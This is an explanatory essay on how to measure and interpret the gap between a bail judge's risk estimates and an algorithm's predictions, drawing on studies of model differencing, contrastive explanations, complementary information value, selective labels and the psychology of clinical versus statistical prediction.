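The judge's estimate is 0.65, which is 0.29 above the outcome model's prediction. Of that gap, 0.14 is systematic and 0.15 has no recorded source. The systematic part comes almost entirely from the address, which she usually treats as a strong warning but which has almost no effect on the outcome model's prediction. She gives missed hearings less weight than they have in the model, though she might have guessed that she was stricter about them.

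Shapley values are linear, so a feature's share of the difference between two models equals the difference between its shares in each. This is why the last column can be calculated by subtraction, provided both explanations use the same past cases and fill in unknown features in the same way. If the two averages differ, the table also needs an entry for that difference. For example, if the judge's average estimate were 0.40, 0.10 of the gap would come from her general strictness, not from any feature of this defendant.

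Nobody can divide the remaining 0.15 in this way. A program can rerun a model with the address hidden, but the judge would have to decide the same defendant's case again with her memory of him erased, which is impossible. The 0.15 may reflect private information, noise or a fault in the policy model, and the arithmetic can't separate them.

The split between the two parts also depends on how good the policy model is. A useless model that always predicted her average of 0.30 would make the systematic part −0.06 and the remainder 0.35. A better model might capture her reaction to something else in the file, such as the absence of a home telephone number, and move some of the 0.15 into the systematic part. A large remainder can therefore mean either that the judge did something unusual or that the policy model captures her usual behavior poorly.

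When features are correlated, an explanation can show differences between models whose predictions are identical. Suppose the outcome model uses the address, the policy model uses the telephone area code, and the two always match. Each model adds 0.16 for an out-of-state defendant, so their predictions are the same. If the explanation program fills in unknown features at random, the difference column will show −0.16 for the address and +0.16 for the area code. If the program draws only from matching cases, which is the better convention here, each feature gets 0.08 in both models and the differences disappear.

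The judge can check the address entry by changing the defendant's address to a local one and rerunning both models. Suppose one defendant in five lives out of state and both models add up their features. The policy model's prediction would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, and the outcome model's from 0.36 to about 0.35. This would confirm that the models weight the address differently, but it wouldn't show which model weights it correctly.

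### When the judge only says yes or no

Courts rarely ask a judge for a numerical estimate of risk. They record only whether she jailed or released the defendant, so a policy model can only learn the probability that she will jail someone. Subtracting a 36% chance of missing court from a 70% chance of being jailed would make no sense, because the two percentages measure different things.

One solution is to turn the outcome model's prediction into a recommendation. If the court's rule is to jail defendants whose predicted risk exceeds 40%, this defendant should be released. If we code jail as 1 and release as 0, the judge who jails him deviates from the recommendation by 1. If the policy model gave jail a probability of 0.70, the systematic part of that deviation is 0.70 and the remainder is 0.30.

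The remainder can now be zero only when the policy model is certain, even if that model describes her perfectly. If it correctly predicts that she jails 70% of such defendants, the remainder will be 0.30 when she jails one and −0.70 when she releases one. A remainder in a single case is therefore no sign that she did anything unusual, and only the average over many cases can reveal a fault in the policy model.

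The 40% rule also distorts the attributions. A feature that raises the predicted risk from 39% to 41% gets credit for changing the recommendation, while one that raises it from 41% to 90% gets none because the recommendation stays the same.

Worse, yes-or-no decisions don't separate disagreement about the risk from disagreement about how much risk to tolerate. One judge may put a defendant's risk at 36% and jail anyone above 30%, while another puts it at 65% and jails anyone above 50%. Both jail the defendant, so we can't tell from the decision alone whether a judge has a higher estimate of the risk or less tolerance for it.

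Many decisions together could show whether a judge cares only about the risk that the outcome model predicts. If she does, she should jail local and out-of-state defendants equally often when their predicted risks are equal. *VERBA* (2025), a paper on describing the differences between models, mentions using a simple model, such as a logistic regression, to predict one model's output from the features and the other model's output. The same method could be used to predict the judge's decisions from the file and the outcome model's prediction. A large weight on the address would show that it affects her decisions beyond its effect on the predicted risk. She might still have a good reason for considering it, such as the cost of bringing someone back from another state.

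### Finding the cases where two models disagree

A court would have to read hundreds of tables like the one above to compare a judge with the outcome model over a whole year. Several methods, which engineers developed for other purposes, instead look for the kinds of case in which two models disagree. *What Changed?*, by Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, describes businesses that regularly retrain a model. The new version may deviate from the old one for some segments while overall accuracy stays the same.

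*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that trains a third model, written as a set of rules, to predict where the first two will differ. For the judge, one rule might be "If the defendant lives out of state and has missed at most one hearing, the policy model predicts jail and the outcome model predicts that he will return." The method needs only the two models' outputs, so it works for any pair of models. It also suits yes-or-no decisions better than subtraction does. But a short list of rules is approximate and may leave out disagreements that don't fit a simple pattern.

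A rule of this kind shows where the models differ but not what they have in common. In *Interpretable differencing of machine learning models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) approximate both models with decision trees that share their first branches and diverge only later. A reader could see, for example, that the policy model and the outcome model both split first on the number of missed hearings and then differ in how they use the address. Haldar and colleagues argue that seeing the shared branches helps users relate the differences to their own understanding of the system. In their tests, the descriptions were concise and at least as faithful to the models as those from simpler approaches.

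Even good models often disagree with each other. In *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021) compared classifiers that were trained for the same task and differed in performance by less than 5%. The classifiers disagreed on between 10.64% and 28.81% of the validation cases, depending on the dataset.

The DIG method finds the borders of disagreements between classifiers. It links each training case to similar cases that have a different prediction or on which the classifiers disagree. It then repeatedly halves the distance between two linked cases and reruns the classifiers at each midpoint. The result is an interval, such as "the classifiers disagree about this defendant if his age is between 23 and 26". Because the search runs between real cases, it avoids large regions of the data where no defendant exists.

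The figures in Renard and colleagues are relevant because the gap between the judge and the model depends on which outcome model the court bought. An equally accurate model might have predicted 0.50 for this defendant, which would have removed the systematic difference between the outcome model and the judge's policy model. A court should check whether equally accurate models disagree about the defendant before it asks the judge to explain the difference.

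Language models can put such differences into words. In one test, *VERBA* compared two models of the same type trained on different data about blood donation. On the cases where the two models disagreed, the descriptions reached accuracies of 0.82 and 0.88 for logistic regressions, while those by Google's Gemini reached 0.71 for decision trees. A judge could read such a description quickly, but in the worst of these results it would be wrong about more than a quarter of the disagreements.

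Images are harder, because no short list of features describes them. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, found that existing explanation methods failed to recover known differences between image models. Their method compares the models' internal representations of the images and shows where they differ. It can compare the software of two scanners, but it can't compare software with a radiologist, because no program can read out her representation of a scan.

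These methods all compare models, so they can describe only the systematic part of the judge's disagreement. A court could instead apply the first method directly to her deviations by training rules to predict when she will depart from the recommendation. That would avoid the errors of a policy model, but it would need a long record of her decisions, and the rules would still cover only features in the file.

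### Contrasting the model's choice with the likely human choice

An explanation can take account of the person without measuring the gap in numbers. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) start from the social science finding that someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is what the person expected. They call an explanation that supports only P "unilateral". For example, if a system recommends one drug to a doctor who had another in mind, a list of the first drug's merits doesn't explain why the system recommended it over the second.

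Earlier contrastive methods usually took Q to be the model's own second choice. Buçinca and colleagues instead predicted Q with a model of human choices. They tested this by asking participants to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, a task that needs no medical training. One of these people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggested pilates, told participants that many people would choose resistance training, and explained that pilates does more for flexibility.

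Both choices came from the same kind of scoring formula, which adds up how well an exercise suits a person's fitness, goals and preferences. A kinesiology expert's choices determined one set of weights, and the choices of 20 laypeople determined the other. Once the program had an exercise from each, it compared them on every aspect c:

contrast on c = w(c) × [ g(c, model's choice) − g(c, likely human choice) ]

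Here g(c, exercise) is how well the exercise suits Natalie on aspect c, and w(c) is the expert's weight for that aspect. A positive result favours the model's choice, and a negative result favours the human's. The language model GPT-4 then turned the results into prose and added facts, for example that pilates lengthens the muscles.

This comparison uses the expert's weights on both sides and the laypeople's weights only to select the exercise to argue against. The explanation therefore shows why resistance training is worse by the expert's standards, but not why a person would prefer it. Somebody who chose it for Natalie may know that pilates is better for flexibility but care more about muscle. To address that person, the program would have to compare the two sets of weights, as the table for the judge does.

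The model of human choices was also fairly rough. It predicted with 69% accuracy which of two exercises a layperson would prefer. For 60% of a set of new characters, it gave the same answer as the expert's model. When this happened in the experiment, the program used the human model's second choice, so the exercise that "many people would choose" was the wrong answer that the model rated most likely.

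For the experiment, Buçinca and colleagues recruited 800 American adults online and kept 628 for the analysis. Each participant answered five questions alone, fourteen with whatever help their group received, and five more alone. They could therefore measure what people had learned as well as how well they did with help. The simulated AI was right on ten of the fourteen questions. The groups' results, adjusted for their scores on the first five questions, were:

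| Help during the fourteen questions | Correct answers afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |

Participants who saw the contrast with a predicted human choice learned significantly more than those who saw a unilateral explanation (p = 0.02). The two groups were about equally accurate while they had help (56% and 58%).

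It is less clear that anticipating the person's answer caused the improvement. The difference between a predicted and a random alternative was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). A participant's own first choice is the perfect alternative to contrast with, since it requires no prediction, yet the group whose explanations used it did no better than the group with predicted choices. The comparison is not quite fair, because participants whose first choice matched the AI's got a unilateral explanation. The first-choice group also saw the explanation after committing to a choice, and reported feeling less competent and less free in their choices.

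The contrast did not reduce overreliance, which means following a recommendation when it is wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for those without it. Buçinca and colleagues point out that the alternative on these questions was also wrong, and usually worse, so the contrast may have made the AI's choice look good. Participants who rejected the AI's choice were also drawn to the alternative they saw, whether the program had predicted it or picked it at random.

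Buçinca and colleagues expect contrastive explanations to be most useful when there are many options. When a judge chooses between jail and release, the alternative is obvious, so a prediction of her choice adds little. They also suggest modeling the individual instead of the average layperson, for example by training a model on a clinician's past choices. Their data support this suggestion, since people often chose different exercises for the same character. But the experiment measured learning only minutes later and in people with no expertise, so it can't show whether an experienced doctor would learn from these explanations.

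### What the model knows that the decision does not yet reflect

A gap can be large without mattering much. If the judge's decisions and the outcome model differ on the address, but the address hardly affects who returns to court, she gains little from hearing about it. The model may also contain useful information that her decisions have never reflected. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the value of this complementary information in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*.

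Their framework needs a payoff for each combination of decision and outcome. In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 50 points, getting caught in the rain without one costs 100, and the other two combinations cost nothing. R(V) is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information V, knows how it relates to the outcomes and always makes the best choice. The complementary value of V, given a person's decisions D, is:

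ACIV(V; D) = R(D and V) − R(D)

ACIV stands for agent-complementary information value. Suppose a woman takes her umbrella on half of all days, and it rains on 40% of the days she takes it and 20% of the days she doesn't. An ideal decision-maker who saw only her choices would copy them and lose an average of 30 points on days with the umbrella and 20 on days without it, or 25 overall. A perfect forecast would reduce the loss to zero, so its ACIV is 25. A forecast that always matched her choice would have an ACIV of zero, because it would add nothing to what her choices already reveal.

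The measure detects missing information but not bad decisions. If she took her umbrella on every dry day and left it at home whenever it rained, the ideal decision-maker could do the opposite and never lose a point. So no forecast would have any complementary value for her, even though every decision she made was wrong.

To estimate the value from data, a program trains one model to predict the outcome from the person's decisions and another to predict it from the decisions plus V. For each past case, it picks the best decision according to each model and looks up the payoff that decision would have earned. The average difference in payoff is the estimated ACIV. This method needs the models' probabilities to be accurate. Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall from the best achievable result, which depends on how inaccurate those probabilities are.

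ILIV-SHAP applies the same idea to a single prediction. ILIV stands for instance-level agent-complementary information value, which is the value of one particular piece of information. Ordinary SHAP records how far the average prediction, v(S), moves when one more feature becomes known. ILIV-SHAP records how much more useful the prediction becomes:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ u(v(S ∪ {i})) − u(v(S)) ]

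The weights are the same as before. The new term, u(q), is the payoff the ideal decision-maker would gain from the prediction q if she already knew the person's decision. The program calculates this gain over cases with the same full model prediction as this one. A feature can therefore change the prediction a lot and still get a small value if people had already taken it into account.

Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 Americans recruited online, who estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant first priced twelve houses alone and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. They saw six features of each house, but two, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, appeared only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales. Participants could hardly use these two, so an AI that did use them would provide information they lacked.

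One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.30% and 14.51%. Their complementary value, measured in the same percentage error, was 4.61% for the first and 2.00% for the second. Participants saw either no explanation, ordinary SHAP values, or SHAP values with highlights on features whose ILIV-SHAP values passed a threshold. On a sample screen for the first AI, Feature Y appeared first, although it lowered the predicted price by only $6,200 and the lack of a fireplace lowered it by $13,300.

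The AI's help reduced participants' average percentage error by the following number of percentage points:

| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI with four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the first AI, the highlights improved estimates by about one percentage point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). SHAP alone made almost no difference. With the second AI, which had less to add, participants who saw the highlights improved less than the other two groups. Highlights may therefore do harm when they draw attention to features that people already use well.

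The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that an AI with more complementary information helps people more. Across all explanations, the reductions were 6.24 points for the first AI and 5.96 for the second, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the second AI helped slightly more. Guo and colleagues also examined earlier data on four tasks in which people received AI advice. People improved most on the task with the highest complementary value, judging art, but they improved more on the task with the lowest, about cities, than on one about census data, so people don't automatically use the information a model offers.

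The low p-values also deserve some caution because the significance tests treat the 840 estimates in the highlight group as separate observations. Only 70 people made those estimates, and one person's estimates tend to be similar. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept in which they deliberately included the complementary information. A real court would not know beforehand which features its judges had failed to use.

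They also calculated information values for existing data, where nobody had planted a gap. One example compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays with five image models, using blood tests to determine which patients had heart trouble. Each model contained at least 20% of the total available information value that the reports had not captured, and the reports contained information that the models lacked. In another example, 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. The AI's predictions had about 65% of the available information value, people's own judgments had 15%, and their judgments after seeing the AI's predictions had only 30%. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgments than to the AI's, so people could have improved by paying attention to it.

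The X-ray figure may overstate what the radiologists had missed, because Guo and colleagues reduced each written report to one of three labels (positive, negative or uncertain) to make the calculation manageable. A radiologist may have noticed and described a slightly enlarged heart, but if the report is labelled "uncertain", the calculation counts that observation as information the radiologist did not use. The same problem would arise with judges if the data recorded only the decision to jail and not the reasoning behind it.

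ILIV-SHAP also describes people in general unless it has a long record of one person's decisions. The highlights in the house-price experiment came from other people's earlier estimates, so a participant who understood fireplaces unusually well saw the same highlights as everyone else. A court would also have to agree on the payoffs, including how many missed court dates are as bad as one needless month in jail. Guo and colleagues partly avoid this problem by checking whether one source of information is more valuable than another under every possible payoff. One of the five models in their X-ray data met this test.

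The framework depends most on known outcomes. Every house in Ames had a sale price, and the X-ray patients had blood tests. A court has no such outcome for the defendants a judge jailed, so it can't directly calculate what the outcome model would have added to those decisions.

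## Can an explanation show that a single deviation was a mistake?

Suppose the judge jails the defendant with the 36% risk, although the court's 40% rule recommends release. A comparison of her policy model with the outcome model points to his out-of-state address as the explanation for the deviation. That alone does not show that jailing him was a mistake.

That conclusion needs four premises that the explanation doesn't supply:

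- The model predicts what the judge should base her decision on.
- The judge has no relevant private information.
- The judge and the people who set the 40% rule agree on how bad a needless jailing is compared with a missed court date.
- The model is reliable for defendants like this one.

An explanation can describe the model's calculation perfectly even if all four are false.

### What the model predicts

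A model may predict something close to, but different from, what people want to know. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts a radiologist's in-the-moment diagnoses when its designers want to capture her reflective judgment. If she thinks about a scan for longer and then deviates from the prediction, her new diagnosis may be the judgment the designers wanted.

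Many criminal risk tools have a similar problem, because they predict arrests while courts want to know about crimes. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so he has probably committed fewer crimes than the other person. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, he is also less likely to commit a crime in future. But the police are more likely to arrest him, so a model that predicts arrests will raise his score because of where he lives.

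An attribution of +0.05 for his neighbourhood would then describe the prediction accurately, but a judge who cares about crime should, if anything, lower her estimate because of it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving out such a feature makes a model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crimes. No dataset records every offence, so someone has to assume how neighbourhood relates to crime. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, they had to simulate the later crimes.

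Missed court dates are easier to measure. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) put more confidence in studies of such outcomes because the outcomes depend less on how many police officers an area has. But even a perfect forecast may cover only part of a decision. In sentencing, a judge also considers what punishment the offender deserves and whether it will deter others, so a sentence isn't wrong just because it is longer than the offender's risk would justify.

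### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known example of private information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one.

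An explanation of the prediction would not help. It might show that the professor goes to the cinema most weeks and lives nearby, which is true but has nothing to do with his leg.

The example is convincing because the fact is certain, its effect is overwhelming and the formula can't already have taken it into account. Judges' private information seldom meets all these conditions. A judge can be fairly sure that a defendant refused to look at her, but that may be weak evidence of whether he will return to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful information that an algorithm lacks, such as a gang tattoo, from distractions such as demeanour, and a judge in a busy courtroom may find it hard to tell them apart. She can also count a fact twice. If the defendant tells her that he has lost his job and the model uses employment, the model's prediction may already reflect the job loss.

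Meehl didn't think clinicians should override formulas freely. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, his conclusion that the evidence strongly favours statistical prediction has stood up extremely well. The review also praises his defence of applying group probabilities to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. But a judge has to decide before she knows what he will do, and if she knows nothing that sets him apart from the group, the group's rate is her best guide. To justify deviating from it, she needs a specific fact about him, not just the general point that every defendant is different.

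Judges do often cite such facts. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated a set of short decision trees that predicted the decisions about equally well. In about 18% of cases, every one of the magistrate's trees mispredicted the decision. The researchers read the records of 100 of these cases and traced every misprediction to errors on forms, or to charges in other counties or case details that were missing from the data.

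In one case, the defendant had missed court but said he had been in custody elsewhere at the time. In two other cases, the men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate released him on a personal bond, which requires no money up front. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their baby, and the magistrate refused him a personal bond.

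Manchanda and colleagues call all this noise in the data, though to the magistrate much of it is private information. The study can't show how much that information improved the decisions, because it has no data on what the defendants did next. It also relies on the magistrates' written reasons, and correctly predicted cases may have just as many unrecorded details. Still, the study gives good reason to ask a judge what she knew before calling her deviation a mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that some judges in a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang did better than the algorithm's recommendations.

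### How bad each error is

A judge can accept the 36% and still jail the defendant. Let K be the harm of jailing someone who would have returned, and L the harm of releasing someone who then misses court. If p is the chance that he will miss court, jailing him does less expected harm when:

p × L > (1 − p) × K, which means p > K / (K + L)

The 40% rule therefore treats a missed court date as one and a half times as bad as a needless jailing. A judge who thinks it is twice as bad would jail anyone whose risk is above 33%, including this defendant. She accepts the model's estimate of 36%, so an explanation of that estimate gives her no reason to change her mind.

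Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the choice of threshold as normative, and interpret some differences between strict and lenient judges as preferences for one type of error over the other. But a judge might not be entitled to her preference. If the law sets the threshold at 40% and she uses a different one, she has made a legal mistake. This follows from the law and not from the model, whose calculation would be the same under any threshold.

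Errors also affect the judge personally. Everyone can see when a defendant she released misses court, but nobody can show that a defendant she jailed would have returned.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) found evidence that such costs matter. From March 2011, Kentucky used a checklist to score each defendant's risk of rearrest or a missed court date from 0 to 24. Officers could tell the judge by telephone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk (fewer than 14 points). The way risk was calculated did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

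The risk levels were already available, so this recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations affect judges only by informing them about risk. In the roughly 131,000 cases Albright examined, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants got bail without having to pay before the law took effect. Afterward, that share rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the share for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation.

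Part of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously done in only about 80% of cases. She therefore compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point cutoff. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail before the law, and 12.7 percentage points more likely afterwards. She attributes at least 4.6 points of that 6.2-point increase to the recommendation itself, which amounts to a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions for these defendants.

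She also checked misdemeanour cases in which the defendant had no points. A judge hardly needs a label to see that such a person is low risk, yet the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice. The results fit this explanation, but Albright didn't measure judges' fear of blame. Some judges may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have preferred not to give a reason. Whichever explanation is right, decisions changed although the method of predicting risk did not.

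Whether a judge deviates can therefore reflect how much the judge minds being blamed. Kentucky also recommended lenient bail in 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously granted it in only 32%. Matching their earlier practice would have required a cutoff of about 4 points instead of 14. Many deviations may have come from this difference in leniency, without any disagreement about who was risky.

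### Reliability for cases like this one

A model can predict well overall but poorly for a particular kind of defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well a tool ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a score doesn't show whether defendants with a predicted risk of 36% miss court 36% of the time, which very few validation studies report.

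Even if the defendants do miss court 36% of the time, as the model predicts, that average can hide large differences in risk. Suppose a group of 100 contains 80 local defendants, of whom 24 will miss court, and 20 from out of state, of whom 12 will. The model's prediction is accurate for the group as a whole, but the risk is 30% for the local defendants and 60% for the others, so the judge would be right to consider where a defendant lives.

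A court could avoid this by checking how often out-of-state defendants miss court. But it can check only the defendants whom judges released, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this difficulty, in which the recorded outcomes are a consequence of human decisions.

Suppose judges released 50 of 100 out-of-state defendants with similar files and jailed the rest. Of the 50 released, 18 (36%) missed court, compared with 35% of released local defendants with otherwise similar files. A model trained on these outcomes will learn that an out-of-state address adds only one percentage point to the risk of missing court.

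If the judges chose whom to jail roughly at random, the model is correct. But they may have jailed the defendants who admitted at the hearing that they did not intend to come back. If, say, 40 of the 50 would have missed court, the true risk for the whole group would be 58%. The court's data look identical in both situations. In the second, the address has almost no weight in the model because judges had already jailed the people for whom it was a good predictor of missing court.

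*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates something other than what people want to know. Here, it estimates the risk of a defendant whom a judge would consider safe enough to release, but this judge has decided that the defendant isn't safe enough.

Without further assumptions, the data show only that the risk for the whole group lies between 18%, if none of the jailed defendants would have missed court, and 68%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only partial answers for cases where the judge may have information that isn't in the data. Money bail complicates this further, because some defendants pay it and go free. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018)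 notes that if one of them returns to court, the data don't show whether he would have returned without bail.

Researchers can narrow the range when courts assign cases to judges at random. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, so the behavior of the additional defendants whom lenient judges release shows what some of those jailed by strict judges would have done. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* used this kind of comparison to estimate that following an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. If that is right, judges collectively make many mistakes, but the estimate covers all their decisions together and doesn't identify which were mistaken. It also depends on assumptions about the defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail.

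### When the outcome is known

When a judge deviates by releasing a defendant, the outcome does provide evidence, since the defendant either comes to court or doesn't. But one missed court date doesn't prove that the release was a mistake. If a judge releases 100 people who each have a 36% chance of missing court, about 36 will miss it, even if she was right to release every one.

Suppose a judge estimates a man's risk of missing court at 36% and the model estimates it at 60%. She releases him, and he misses court. An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now favour the model's, because a missed date is more probable at 60% than at 36%. But the observer's confidence in the model's estimate should rise only from 50% to 62.5%. If the man had come to court, the observer's confidence in the judge's estimate would have risen to about 61.5%.

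People are likely to draw a much stronger conclusion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite experiments in which jurors and judges showed hindsight bias, the tendency to think, after an event has happened, that it was predictable. Albright describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man with low bail went on to kill. One of the critics' complaints was that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. If that complaint was justified, it was because of what people knew when they set the bail, not because of the killing.

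### How often a deviation has to be right

Where the right answers are known, as when a biopsy settles whether a tumour is malignant, researchers can count how many deviations were mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases. A doctor deviates from it in 30% of the cases where it is wrong and 15% of those where it is right:

| | Model right (80 cases) | Model wrong (20 cases) |
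|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the model | 68 correct | 14 incorrect |
| Doctor deviates | 12 incorrect | 6 correct |

She deviates 18 times and is correct in 6 of them. Her accuracy is 74%, compared with 80% if she had always followed the model. She knows something the model doesn't, since she is twice as likely to deviate when it is wrong as when it is right. But this isn't enough to match the model's accuracy, because the model is right four times as often as it is wrong, so she has more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix an incorrect one.

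To break even, she must correct as many answers as she spoils. If the model's accuracy is q, this requires:

(rate of deviation when the model is wrong) / (rate of deviation when it is right) = q / (1 − q)

If the model is 80% accurate, she must deviate four times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. The required ratio is nine at 90% accuracy and 1.5 at 60%.

Twelve of her 18 deviations were bad, so without other information, any one of them has a two-thirds chance of being a mistake. That is a good reason for her to look again. But this estimate comes from her record and the model's. An explanation of the prediction improves the estimate only if it helps to separate the 12 bad deviations from the 6 good ones.

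The figure can also be misleading if the cases differ. Suppose the model is right in 72 of 80 ordinary cases but only 8 of 20 unusual ones, so it is again right in 80 of 100 overall. In the ordinary cases, the doctor must deviate nine times as often when the model is wrong as when it is right to match the model's accuracy. In the unusual cases, she would do better than the model even if she deviated at random.

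The count also gives every error equal weight. If each of her 6 corrections catches a cancer and each of her 12 errors leads to an unnecessary biopsy, her deviations may benefit her patients overall, even though they lower her accuracy.

### What an explanation can do for one case

An explanation can give the judge a fact to check. If it shows that a missed hearing raised a defendant's predicted risk, she can ask him about it. He may say, like the man in Harris County, that he was in custody elsewhere, and jail records can show whether he was. If he was, she should rerun the model with the entry corrected instead of subtracting the missed hearing's attribution from the prediction.

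A judge may have deviated because she made a mistake about the facts. Suppose she released a man because she believed he had never missed a hearing, but the explanation cites two missed hearings that are in his file. She was wrong about the file, though she may still have been right to release him. The court's record of her decision can also be wrong, in which case she may not have deviated at all. Manchanda and colleagues found a form on which the magistrate had ticked more than one type of bail, so the data recorded a release on personal bond even though the written comments gave reasons against one.

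An explanation can also reveal a factor that the judge knows is irrelevant or misrecorded. If she knows that police concentrate on one neighbourhood, she can discount the points that a model that predicts arrests adds for living there. But she needs a reason to believe the factor is irrelevant to her decision, not just a dislike of it. She should also test whether removing it changes the prediction, because some attribution methods assign importance to features the model never used.

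For the defendant she jailed, the explanation points to his address. She can ask where he lives now, whether he has family nearby and how he would get to court. If he moved back to the county last month, her main reason for jailing him disappears. If he has a one-way ticket abroad for tomorrow, she has found a broken leg. If she learns nothing like this, her decision rests on her habit of distrusting out-of-state addresses, and his case alone can't show whether that habit is sound.

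## What do repeated deviations reveal about the person?

One case can't show whether the judge is right to distrust out-of-state addresses, but her record over several years might. Suppose her policy model predicts that she will estimate a 50% risk of a missed court date for each of 200 defendants. She instead estimates 65% for half of them and 35% for the other half, for reasons that aren't in the file. She releases all 200, and the court records who returns.

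If half of each group misses court, her adjustments were noise. If 65% of the first group and 35% of the second miss it, she had private information and used it well. If the rates are 55% and 45%, she noticed something real but overreacted to it.

A habit is different because the policy model can predict it. If she regularly adds 16 percentage points for an out-of-state address, but defendants with such an address miss court only one percentage point more often than similar local defendants, she gives the address too much weight.

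In the earlier notation, h is her estimate and p is the policy model's prediction of it. Let r be the difference between them, h − p, and let y be 1 if the defendant misses court and 0 if he doesn't. Then:

average of (h − y)² = average of (p − y)² + average of r² − 2 × average of r(y − p)

The left side is her average squared error, and the first term on the right is the policy model's. Her adjustments always add the second term to her error, and only the third can offset it. The third term is large when defendants she rates above p miss court at a rate higher than p. In the example, her error equals that of her own policy model if the two groups miss court at rates of 57.5% and 42.5%. Her adjustments therefore improve her accuracy only if the true risk moves more than half as far from p as her estimate does.

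### Why a model of a person can beat that person

A policy model is fitted to a person's judgments, not to outcomes, yet it can be more accurate than the person. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from personality test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgments. On average, the psychologists' judgments correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the models' predictions correlated 0.31. The psychologists sometimes judged similar profiles differently, and the models left out that inconsistency.

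The gain was small because the models kept the psychologists' mistaken weights. In a later summary, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that a formula fitted to the actual diagnoses reached 0.46. Dawes also reported that linear models with random weights of the right sign averaged 0.30. A policy model can therefore be more accurate than a person without capturing how much weight the person gives to anything.

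In 1960, Paul Hoffman warned against treating such a model as a description of thinking. He called these models "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures. Suppose a judge jails defendants who have missed two hearings unless they have a job. A linear model with a large weight on missed hearings and a smaller one on employment might predict nearly all her decisions, although she never adds anything up. Telling her that she "gives employment a weight of −0.02" would therefore misdescribe how she decides.

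Her policy model can still predict whom she will jail, and the court can compare those predictions with outcomes. But a court that wants to change how she thinks needs more than a model that fits her decisions well. Manchanda and colleagues built a set of equally accurate decision trees for each Texas magistrate, which is one way to avoid mistaking a single model for the magistrate's reasoning.

### Bail judges and an algorithm at the same release rate

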